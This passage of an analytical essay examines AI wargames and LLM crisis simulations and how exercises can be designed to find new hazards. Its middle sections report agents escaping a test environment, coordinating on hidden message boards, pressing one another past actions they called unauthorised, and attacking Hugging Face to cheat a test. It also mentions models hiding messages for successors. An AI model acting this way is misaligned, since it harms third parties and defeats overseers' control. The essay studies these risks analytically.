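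GPT-5.2 played very differently when the game had a deadline. Without one, it won none of its four games against other models and typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and typically went as far as threatening all-out nuclear attack. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a much larger threat and won. Schelling doubted that one person alone could produce a real misunderstanding between two parties, but two models with separate private reasoning apparently can.

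The deadline result may point to a new pathway. An army that tested a model as a crisis adviser only in open-ended exercises could conclude that it was too cautious, then receive very aggressive advice in a real emergency with a time limit. Payne recommends, roughly, repeating the tests with a deadline, which a general warning that AI might escalate a war wouldn't lead anyone to do. But he admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories they came with. In one deadline scenario, the briefing warned of an imminent enemy attack and said that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

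Panda and Reddie (2026) stress in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games like this provide data on language models, not on the human behaviour behind real conflicts. This is a serious limitation for a nuclear strategist but partly an advantage for somebody studying AI hazards, because the AI itself is playing. In the AI 2027 exercises, a person acts for the AI and has to guess what it would do. But the results apply only to the models and circumstances tested. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne didn't use the companies' top-tier models.

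### The model or the game?

One explanation for this escalation is that the models are disposed to it. Panda and Reddie suggest that the models' training texts contain a great deal of deterrence theory and coercive strategy, and relatively little about calming a crisis.

An experiment that War on the Rocks published later in 2026 suggests instead that escalation comes from the objectives that designers write into a game, rather than from the models' disposition. AI players acted as Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They set their own goals and could attempt any action. They avoided war, though there were some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. The experimenters then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the experimenters gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the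 dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

Payne's rules support this reading. After each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would therefore automatically lose territory. This makes the absence of concessions much less surprising. The designers' assumptions affected the results through adjudication, as they can in a game with human players.

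The briefings also influenced the models' play. Payne described one leader as unpredictable, with an "intuitive with bravado" style of making decisions. Gemini repeated that phrase in its private reasoning and described unpredictability as a tool. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but the label partly describes the character he had written. He replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted whichever side they played.

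Differences between models are the best evidence that disposition affects how they play. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening attacks on cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than hinting at nuclear weapons. The rules were identical, so they can't explain the difference.

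An older result supports the idea that objectives matter. In their border-dispute game, Hogan and Brennen made each leader either a "dove", whose goal was to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", who was to pursue the national interest even if that required a war. In 20 runs of each combination, two doves fought once, a dove and a hawk four times, and two hawks 14 times. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found some escalation in all five models tested, but nuclear use only in rare cases. Payne's study used different models, scenarios and rules, and any of these could explain why nuclear use was nearly universal there.

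The War on the Rocks experimenters say their results are inconclusive because they ran each version only a few times. For example, if they ran the last two versions three times each, only the three runs with the objective might have turned nuclear. Even if the objective made no difference, three nuclear runs and three peaceful ones would still split this way by chance one time in 20. The experimenters also changed at least two things at once compared with Payne, leaving out goals at first and letting the players write their own moves, so repeating the same games even 1,000 times wouldn't show which change mattered.

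Somebody would have to combine the changes systematically to find out. Three models, with and without an objective and with and without a menu, make 12 versions of the game. Playing each version 50 times would take 600 runs, which is practical with models and almost impossible with people. However, every run of a model has the same biases. War on the Rocks compares this to weighing a steak 100 times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Experts would therefore have to play some of the versions too. If the experts also used nuclear weapons when told to settle the dispute on their own terms, it would be harder to attribute the models' use of them to training.

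Both readings could be right. A model told to win a dispute hasn't been told to use nuclear weapons, so it might be disposed to escalate but do so only when it has something to win.

### Models compared with experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in the same wargame. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated such teams. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, matched the experts most closely, choosing 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as they did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

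The simulated discussions matter more than these totals for finding hazards. A single model wrote a whole team's conversation, and Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as "farcical harmony". When they gave the simulated players extreme characters, such as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath", the teams' choices didn't change significantly. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, thought arguments between teammates led to more creative play.

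Hogan and Brennen saw their hawks and doves as evidence that personas do affect a game. But those personas included goals, while Lamparth and colleagues varied the players' backgrounds and characters. Models may respond more to a role's goals than to its background or character. If so, an organiser who wants a disobedient engineer in the game should write down what the engineer wants as well as that he is disobedient.

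These three models are old, and newer ones may write better arguments. Payne's study doesn't update the comparison with human players, because no people played his game. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on the experiment by Rivera and colleagues rather than this one, and it changes the countries, scenarios, actions and models. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), Cohen doubts that better models would solve the problem, arguing that even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are. Losing that would matter especially in a search for dangers nobody has listed.

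### Do models widen the search or narrow it?

Language models learn from existing text, including the published lists of AI hazards, so a model asked for dangers will probably repeat many from those lists. But a new pathway can combine only familiar parts, like the one from missile strikes on data centres to Taiwan, and a model could in principle make many such connections.

Research on other kinds of writing gives some reason for doubt. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. If the same is true of games, the 300th automated run will add far fewer new ideas than the 300th human game.

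Using models from several companies may help less than hoped. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models to be more creative. Some prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but models from different companies still produced similar solutions, mostly digital and technological ones. In an AI wargame, such models could easily miss a concern like the Warsaw players' worry about pork and chicken.

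Better instructions can make a model's outputs less alike. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), researchers asked a model to write fiction and scored how similar the texts were. Giving each imaginary author an individual biography lowered the average similarity score from 0.682 to 0.580. The model's texts also varied more within a genre than human-written ones. In *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025), model-written traffic scenarios were also more varied than the reference set.

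A varied set of scenarios may contain nothing new. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) measured the similarity of 160 model-written scenarios about handling private information and found an average of 0.42, which the researchers took as a sign of broad coverage. These scores compare the scenarios only with one another, so they don't measure whether any of them is new. A set containing a stolen model, an engineered virus and mass unemployment would probably score as varied, although all three dangers are on published lists. The burglary at the testing office, by contrast, would look much like any other story about espionage.

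Researchers can also discourage novelty unintentionally. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used a small OpenAI model to produce 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 workplace tasks. It limited the model to five scenarios per task, partly to avoid "highly speculative edge cases". This was reasonable for a survey of workplace risks, but a danger that nobody has listed may look like a speculative edge case.

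A measure based on real events is more useful for finding hazards. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support*, 23 models wrote risk scenarios for one real AI system, and each received a "hit rate" based on actual incidents. The models differed substantially, and the paper considers a model better if it can write specific scenarios instead of generic warnings. A hit shows that a warning was relevant, but the incident may still have been of a familiar kind.

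Models can also look for hazards without playing a game. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used an established safety-engineering method for working out how each control action in a system could become unsafe. A model suggested ways in which each unsafe action could lead to a loss, and a second copy sorted the suggestions into groups. The researchers say they identified hazardous scenarios that current risk frameworks don't address. They also warn that the models may have skewed which scenarios the study covered, and they present the groups as candidates rather than a complete list. In aviation, *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a system that bases its scenarios on past incident reports, so an expert can check the evidence behind each one. This makes the scenarios more credible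 but also ties them to problems that have already occurred.

Somebody has to read what the models produce. Payne's 21 games generated about 780,000 words of reasoning, or roughly 37,000 a game. At that rate, 300 games would produce 11 million words. An organiser would probably ask another model to summarise the reasoning, and the summary could omit an idea that came up only once, as RAND's summary could.

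## Did the exercises anticipate the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that can plan and use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.) RAND's players had foreseen part of the aftermath, particularly the need to trace AI agents to their owner. But no published account of the earlier exercises describes how such an attack might begin. Specialists already knew about most of the dangers involved, so the games can't be credited with discovering them.

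The people who run these exercises don't seem to have published a comparison of their games with the 2026 incidents, so the comparison below is a first attempt. Designers who kept their session notes may be able to correct it.

### From a missing file to an attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training runs in May. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in an internal service, asking whether other agents had it. Other agents found the notes and began to leave their own, and on 26 May one of them got online. Drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that a newer model, which began training in June, could use the messages that earlier models had left.

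In early July the agents overloaded the service. OpenAI's repair also wiped the messages. The company restarted its tests of how well the models could attack software, and the agents soon set up another message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

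About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for that investigation. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, but mostly after that period, so the only account of those attacks is OpenAI's.

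Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also reached outside networks during internal evaluations. CBS News describes these incidents as apparently smaller.

### An escape from a test

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario also features an attack by uncontrolled AI agents, but its published summary doesn't explain how they escaped. In the July incident, a developer could have done more about the escape than about any other part.

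OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks as they put more effort into a task. Setting tasks that might have no solution therefore helped to cause an attack on another company. This looks like a new pathway, because it suggests giving agents an acceptable way to stop trying, a precaution that doesn't follow from a general warning about rogue AI. It was discovered through an accident rather than a game.

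The agents' motive was also pettier than the ones in the games. Adler played an AI that cared about its own survival, and another player described one that wanted power. The agents in July were trying to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents had a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept it. OpenAI says the program it was using would not have checked how the agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores. An exercise designer might have had trouble getting senior officials to take this scenario seriously.

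The general danger was known before 2026. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, and OpenAI points to a ten-year-old example in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept going round collecting the same targets and never finished the race. People in computer security had also been expecting attacks by AI agents. Hugging Face said the incident fitted the industry's "agentic attacker" scenario, according to ITWeb's *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*. If a player had suggested in 2025 that an AI might break out of a test in order to cheat, only the detailed route could have counted as new, because the danger itself was already on record.

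Somebody in the AI Futures Project's games may have suggested that the AI escape from a test, since the person playing the AI can try anything. But the project's published summary is too short for outsiders to check whether anyone did.

### Many agents and one player

In Robot Insurgency, as in July, many agents act without human control. But RAND's designers included the agents from the start, and the players learn only that the agents are spreading. OpenAI's agents began with separate tasks in separate environments and found one another. They then divided up the work and offered their expertise in exchange for help. In one case, an agent hesitated over an action it had described in its reasoning as unauthorised, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. CBS News reports that some agents also pressed others to sacrifice their own tasks for what they called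 the "collective".

A game in which one person plays every copy of an AI can't produce anything like the message board. The player knows whatever any of the copies knows, so she never needs to leave a note asking for a missing file. The copies also can't put pressure on each other. Schelling's argument about separate centres of decision therefore applies to the AI side of a game too. A game could have produced the message board only if several people had played separate agents, each with their own task and no permission to talk to each other.

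One player in the AI Futures Project's exercise did describe several AIs that had different instructions and came into conflict with each other. The agents in July mostly cooperated instead, although OpenAI found that they also got in one another's way.

Researchers had also already written about secret communication between AI systems, including a model hiding messages for its successor. In June, OpenAI's newer model could read notes that its predecessors had left, though the agents that wrote them seem to have been seeking help with their own tasks rather than planning for the future.

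OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation began because the company also trains agents to work together on shared tasks, and some carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. That explanation is useful to a developer, but a wargame probably couldn't have provided it, because players can imagine what an AI might do but can't reproduce the effects of its training.

### Nine days to find the owner

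RAND's exercises come closest to the real events on attribution, or working out who is behind an attack. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told the BBC that the company didn't know at first where the attack had come from, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began. In Robot Insurgency, the players learn after a week that AI agents are responsible.

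The similar delays are a coincidence. RAND's designers set the gap between two turns at a week, and an expert then told the players the answer, so they did not have to investigate.

The real discoveries also came in the opposite order from those in RAND's exercise. RAND's players first had to ask whether people or an AI had attacked. Hugging Face said in its first public statement that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but it still had to find out whose agents they were and whether a person was directing them.

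The tools RAND's players asked for fit the events of July better than the scenario does. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted a reliable way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner, and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Hugging Face would have benefited from both on 16 July. The scenario made the attacker's identity an obvious question, but the request for a way to distinguish an accident from an attack went a little further, and that distinction turned out to matter. The wider problem was already familiar from RAND's exercises in 1995.

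The players also expected the government to have to rely on the owners of the affected networks for information, and in July the two companies did work out together what had happened. According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected by the attack. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the two investigations were about the same incident.

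Some players wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they thought they would need it for defence. That expectation also held up, as Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

### The developer that didn't know

Smith and colleagues single out China, terrorists and a rogue AI as culprits that would change the players' response. Their list leaves out the actual culprit, an American company that had lost track of its own test.

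OpenAI could have linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach much earlier. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the overloaded service in July didn't know the board existed or didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI made the link 55 days after the agents first accessed the internet. The company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Researchers later found another of the agents' message boards, dating from May, on an obscure German wiki. It held roughly 18,000 messages, CBS News reports.

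The exercises were badly suited to revealing this kind of failure. In Intelligence Rising, two or three people at one table play a whole company, so the others usually hear what one of them notices. In Robot Insurgency, everybody plays a senior official in Washington. Neither exercise has one player who sees the warning and another who needs it, so both present what Perla and McGrady call a "sanitary fantasy" about one's own side.

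The closest match is a written story, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which a hospital network asks an AI model to update the software that dispenses medicine. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. The developer's researchers find in the model's records that it was aware of the risk of an overdose and went ahead. OpenAI's researchers later found something similar in their own agents' records. One agent had reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

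The story anticipated that a developer might learn too late, from its own records, that a model had knowingly taken a dangerous shortcut. But the writers could have thought of this without playing a game.

### Did the pauses contradict Intelligence Rising?

OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company also stopped training its latest models for release. In September, after another agent got around internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

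No team in 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deploying the final technology, radically transformative AI, because of an imminent safety concern. OpenAI's decisions to hold back don't contradict this finding, because none of its models had reached that level. They are more comparable to the decisions of teams that paused development at an earlier stage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought such caution was perhaps less realistic, but the events of 2026 suggest that it was more realistic than they expected.

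The timing also differed, because OpenAI stopped after an accident had harmed another company and become front-page news, while the game's facilitator offered teams a chance to wait before the danger had done its damage. People may be much more willing to stop after an accident. The facilitators could check any records they have to see whether the teams that paused early had just suffered one.

The shelved release is harder to reconcile with the game, because OpenAI held back a model over safety when it had planned to sell it within weeks. This is some evidence that companies don't always put competition ahead of safety at the last moment. But OpenAI wasn't leaving the market to its rivals, since both it and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced models less than two months after the attack became public, as CBS News notes. Testing the finding properly would require a company to withhold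 a system it believed would decide the race, and no company is known to have faced that choice.

### Hindsight and the missing failures

Once people know that something has happened, they tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. This is called hindsight bias, and it can make an old scenario look prophetic. Here are two accurate summaries of Robot Insurgency:

- AI agents that nobody controls carry out a large cyber attack, and investigators need about a week to identify them.
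- Someone attacks drones, vehicles and power supplies, 26 people die in Los Angeles, and AI agents begin taking over factories around the world while officials consider whether to confront China.

Only the first reads like a forecast of July 2026. Someone who has followed the news will probably remember its details and forget those in the second, without meaning to mislead anyone.

The more scenarios there are, the more matches will occur by luck. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations, on subjects including a pandemic, a Chinese programme to build AGI and an energy crisis in Korea. If nine scenarios had ten main details each, and every detail had a one in ten chance of resembling some event in the following year, the designers could expect about nine matches by luck. Vaguer predictions are almost certain to match something. Every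 one of the AI 2027 games included cyberattacks, so any serious cyberattack would match all of them.

RAND says it wants to help people prepare, which can be worthwhile even for events that never happen, so the other scenarios shouldn't count as failed predictions. By the same standard, Robot Insurgency shouldn't count as a successful forecast just because part of it happened. Judging the exercises as forecasts would require a list of everything each one implied, including what didn't happen, and nobody seems to have published one.

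RAND's report is more fairly judged by whether following its advice would have left anyone better prepared. It came out in October 2025, nine months before the attack. Its main priorities were the ability to analyse AI systems and cyber attacks quickly, tougher infrastructure and a plan for responding. A government that had followed this advice might have helped Hugging Face find the source of the attack sooner. But following the advice would have done little to prevent the attack, because none of these priorities concerns how a company tests its own models. OpenAI's remedies include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more monitoring of what its models write as they reason.

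AI companies have since begun planning for a worse incident. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyber attack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. A swarm of agents escaping from a company's internal tests is one possible starting point, and after the events of July, exercise designers need no special foresight to include it.

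Events could prove some of the expectations in these plans wrong. The planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI and run into serious obstacles. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expect a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI says it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. As long as the companies keep the exercises private, outsiders will probably hear about the scenarios that come true but won't be able to count those that don't.

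## How can an exercise be designed so that a claim of discovery can be checked?

A player in one of the 2025 games may have suggested that an AI could break out of a test to cheat, but nobody outside the room can now confirm it. To support a claim of discovery, organisers need a dated record of the idea, evidence that it didn't come from their own materials, and someone else's judgement that it was new. They can arrange for all three before play begins, but these are hard to reconstruct afterwards. No published AI exercise seems to have followed the whole procedure described below, although wargamers and safety engineers have tried most of its parts.

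### List the known hazards before play

The designers first list every danger they can think of on the game's subject. They give this list to someone outside the team, along with the scenario, the rules and any injects. The facilitator adds her own list, because her beliefs will influence her rulings during the game. Suppliers of British military equipment keep a similar list, called a hazard log.

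Each entry should name a precaution as well as a danger. If the designers of the invented 2029 game had written only "espionage", they could later claim to have foreseen the burglary at the federal testing office. Adding the precaution "guard the companies' servers" would have shown that they hadn't thought of guarding the office.

The organisers can prove the date by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single word would change the code, but nobody can work out the list from the code.

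All this takes a few days. Designers who have just listed forty dangers might steer the players towards them. That would waste time but couldn't produce a false discovery, because nothing on the list counts as new. A careless list is a worse problem, because any obvious danger it omits would count as a discovery when a player raised it. The designers should therefore go through the scenario methodically, asking how someone could abuse each rule and each building, as they would if no game were going to follow.

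### Use two design teams and players who know different things

The sponsor then gives the same question to two teams, which write their own scenarios, roles and rules and don't talk to each other until both have filed their results. If the burglary comes up in both games, one designer's assumptions are less likely to explain it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly would like other teams to develop and run role-plays about AI so that people can compare the lessons.

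The closest precedent comes from safety engineering. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Each analysed the hazards of its own design, working from the same requirements and safety standard. The ministry was already paying both because it wanted competing designs, but a wargame's sponsor would have to pay extra for a second team and would gain little if both teams had read the same papers. At least one team should therefore come from another field, such as insurance or emergency planning.

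Players also need to have different backgrounds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that people with a technical background in AI often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while people from policy or business paid more attention to regulation or markets. But the organisers found most groups by word of mouth, and players tended to be young, well educated and affluent, and to come from Europe or North America. A search for unlisted hazards would benefit from including a hospital manager, a union organiser and someone who runs part of the electricity grid.

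Such people are harder to recruit, and they may need an hour's briefing before they can play. Some of their ideas will be technically impossible, but a specialist can reject those later. This is tolerable because without these players, the exercise could miss ideas that nobody else in the room was able to have.

### Record the ideas that never become moves

Free play alone doesn't ensure that every idea is recorded. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, studied the records of American nuclear wargames from the Cold War. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that in some of them, a player suggested using nuclear weapons and teammates laughed or ignored the suggestion. A log of moves would omit those suggestions.

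Each team therefore needs a notetaker, and each player needs a private sheet. Organisers of military games already use written move sheets and surveys after each move, mainly to learn what players intended. Burns and colleagues warn that a survey can bias players by suggesting options. Asking an open question, such as "What did you think of doing and decide against?", only after players have committed to their move would reduce this risk.

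Some dangers arise without any player thinking of them, such as the US team's misreading of the halted Chinese training run. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, describes how analysts can catch such cases by comparing, after each move, the message a team meant to send with the message its opponent received. A nuclear wargame at the US Naval War College collected data this way in 2009.

The extra paperwork slows the game down and requires a notetaker at every table. Free play also makes games harder to compare, as the makers of Intelligence Rising found with their early versions. That difficulty matters less when looking for new hazards than when looking for patterns, because a new hazard only has to come up once.

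### Have a second umpire rule on the same moves

Downes-Martin argues that when a game is about a new kind of problem, the umpires become its dominant players. They decide how the game world works and what each team gets to know, although they understand the problem no better than the players do. He wants analysts to study the umpires' decisions along with everyone else's.

An umpire's ruling can matter a great deal, as one of Pauly's cases shows. In one of the few games in which players used nuclear weapons, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency. The umpires carried it out without asking whether the team still wanted to attack. A participant in the forum pointed out that drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. Someone who read only the outcome would have thought the Soviet team chose nuclear war.

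An easy check is to send the players' written moves to a second umpire, who rules without seeing the first umpire's decisions. If the first umpire gave the burglary a one in two chance and the second gives it one in 20, the organisers should report that the theft succeeded on a disputed ruling. The idea of robbing the testing office is worth following up either way.

This takes one person perhaps an evening. It doesn't show how the game would have gone under the other ruling, since the players continue from only one. To learn that, the organisers would have to run the game again with a different umpire. Intelligence Rising had three facilitators, who led 20, 19 and 15 games (some jointly) and sometimes differed, for example on how to resolve an attempt to nationalise a company. Comparing their games might have shown which findings depended on the umpire, but they published no such comparison.

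### Let people who weren't there judge what is new

When play ends, the organisers remove everything on the sealed lists and pass the remaining candidates to raters who did not attend. The raters compare each candidate with published lists of AI risks. The largest is probably MIT's *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), whose March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Raters are much less likely to mistake a known risk for a new one if they use a pooled list rather than a single framework. When the first edition came out, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks.

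Raters should check players' ideas against the version of the MIT AI Risk Repository that existed on the day of the game. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reported 967 risks in the repository, and the *Repository Update* (2025) added about 200 in December alone. A rater who used a later version could wrongly dismiss an idea that was new when the player thought of it.

An idea can be missing from the repository without being new. Most entries are categories such as "privacy risks", with little detail about how the harm would happen. Slattery and colleagues also left out documents that deal with only one kind of risk, so they would have excluded a paper solely about the theft of model weights. They found risks from several AI systems interacting in only 7% of the frameworks, and they note that the frameworks seldom covered how human decisions and AI behaviour combine to cause harm. Wargames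 are especially likely to turn up both kinds of risk. Raters therefore also have to search specialist papers, developers' safety policies and the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports of AI failures.

Wording also makes hazards hard to compare, because it can differ for the same hazard or match for different ones. In the Ministry of Defence project, one contractor listed "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". An auditor treated these as the same hazard, though the second phrase could also mean that the enemy might hear the vehicle. One contractor's "human error" corresponded to three entries on the other's list, including inadequate training. In AI games, raters can settle such cases by asking whether the candidate hazard requires a new precaution.

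The organisers can also test how often the raters mistake known hazards for new ones. Suppose they mix 12 candidates from the game with 20 known hazards in fresh wording, and the raters label five of those 20 as new. At that rate, the raters would label about three of the game's 12 candidates as new even if all 12 were known. Adding some ideas from people who worked at a desk instead of playing would stop the raters from favouring the game.

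If three raters each spend an hour on each of 30 candidates, the rating takes 90 hours in total, which may be more than the players spent on the game. Raters who weren't present may also misunderstand a move. They should see the notes from the turn in which it happened, but not its outcome, because a dramatic result could make an old idea look important.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard has a 5% chance of coming up in any one game. The chance that it comes up at least once in *n* games is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 19% for four games, the number of times RAND ran Robot Insurgency, and 89% for 43 games, the number in the Intelligence Rising study. Reaching 95% would take 59 games, or about 2,700 hours of players' time if each game had ten players and lasted four and a half hours.

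If the rules make the hazard impossible, no number of games will find it. This is the best argument for paying a second design team. Suppose any given design has a 50% chance of excluding the hazard. Forty-three games of one design would then have a 44% chance of finding it, half the 89% chance when the design allows it. If two teams split the same 43 games, and each team's chance of excluding the hazard is independent of the other's, the chance of finding it rises to 56% because the search no longer depends on one team's rules.

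Notetakers also have to record the hazard when it comes up. If they miss it half the time, its chance of entering the record falls from 5% to 2.5% per game, and the chance of recording it at least once in 43 games of a design that allows it falls from 89% to 66%. As with RAND's short exercises, the calculation assumes that the games are independent.

### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking, and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspectors had missed.

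To apply it to wargames, suppose that one game finds 12 hazards and another finds 10, with six on both lists. (These numbers are also invented.) The second game found six of the first game's 12, or half. If it found half of all the hazards there are, its 10 must be half of 20. As a formula, the estimated total is the two counts multiplied together and divided by the overlap:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two games found 16 different hazards between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain.

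Now suppose there really are 20 hazards, but the same designers wrote both games. The games again find 12 and 10 hazards, but because the scenarios are similar, eight are on both lists. The estimate falls to 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Since the games found 14 different hazards, only one appears to be missing, and a sponsor would probably end the search with six still to be found.

Caseley and colleagues tried the method on the two military contractors. Halfway through the project, the contractors had listed 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common. Together they had found 64, and the estimated total was about 84. The hazards that only one contractor had listed included excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, so even experienced safety engineers had overlooked hazards that seem obvious. At the end, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. Together they contained 46, and the estimated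 total was 47.

The contractors had probably become more thorough, and the project had dropped some optional features that brought their own hazards. But a different auditor did the matching the second time, without seeing the first auditor's results. This kept the second comparison independent, but the overlap could also have grown because the second auditor was more willing to treat two descriptions as the same hazard.

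AI games strain the method's assumptions much more than equipment or software does.

- **The set of hazards stays the same between searches.** Two software inspectors read the same document. Players create some of the hazards themselves, and the testing office can be robbed only in a game where somebody has set one up. New AI models also change the dangers between one game and the next.
- **Every hazard is equally easy to find.** Almost every group of players thinks of stealing model weights, and hardly any think of pork and chicken. If most of the overlap consists of obvious dangers, the estimate will be too low.
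- **The searches are independent.** Shared designers, umpires, players or reading all increase the overlap.
- **Every item is real and correctly matched.** If two of the hazards that only the first game found are impossible, and so are two that only the second found, the true counts are 10 and 8. The estimate then falls from 20 to about 13.

The method is unreliable even for software. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several versions of it on real software inspections. The estimates tended to be too low. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Estimates were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors, so by analogy a sponsor would want at least four separately designed games.

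*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reports simulations in which a correction devised by the statistician Chapman works best when there are only two inspectors. Applied to the invented games, it lowers the first estimate from 20 to about 19 and leaves the second at about 15, so it does not correct for designers who share the same blind spots.

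Another method needs only one series of games. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses it as a baseline when estimating the chance of an unseen failure in tests of AI systems. The tester divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 43 games each had one main hazard, and 12 of those hazards came up only once, the chance that the next game's main hazard would be new is about 12 in 43, or 28%. But the paper's formula for a 95% upper limit adds 77 percentage points to that estimate, so the true chance could be anything up to 100%. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take about 2,550 games.

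A sponsor can still learn something from these estimates once somebody has removed the impossible hazards. Most of the remaining errors make the estimate of missing hazards too low, so a high estimate is a good reason to continue the search. A low estimate doesn't justify stopping, especially since neither method counts hazards that the rules exclude.

### Following up a candidate outside the game

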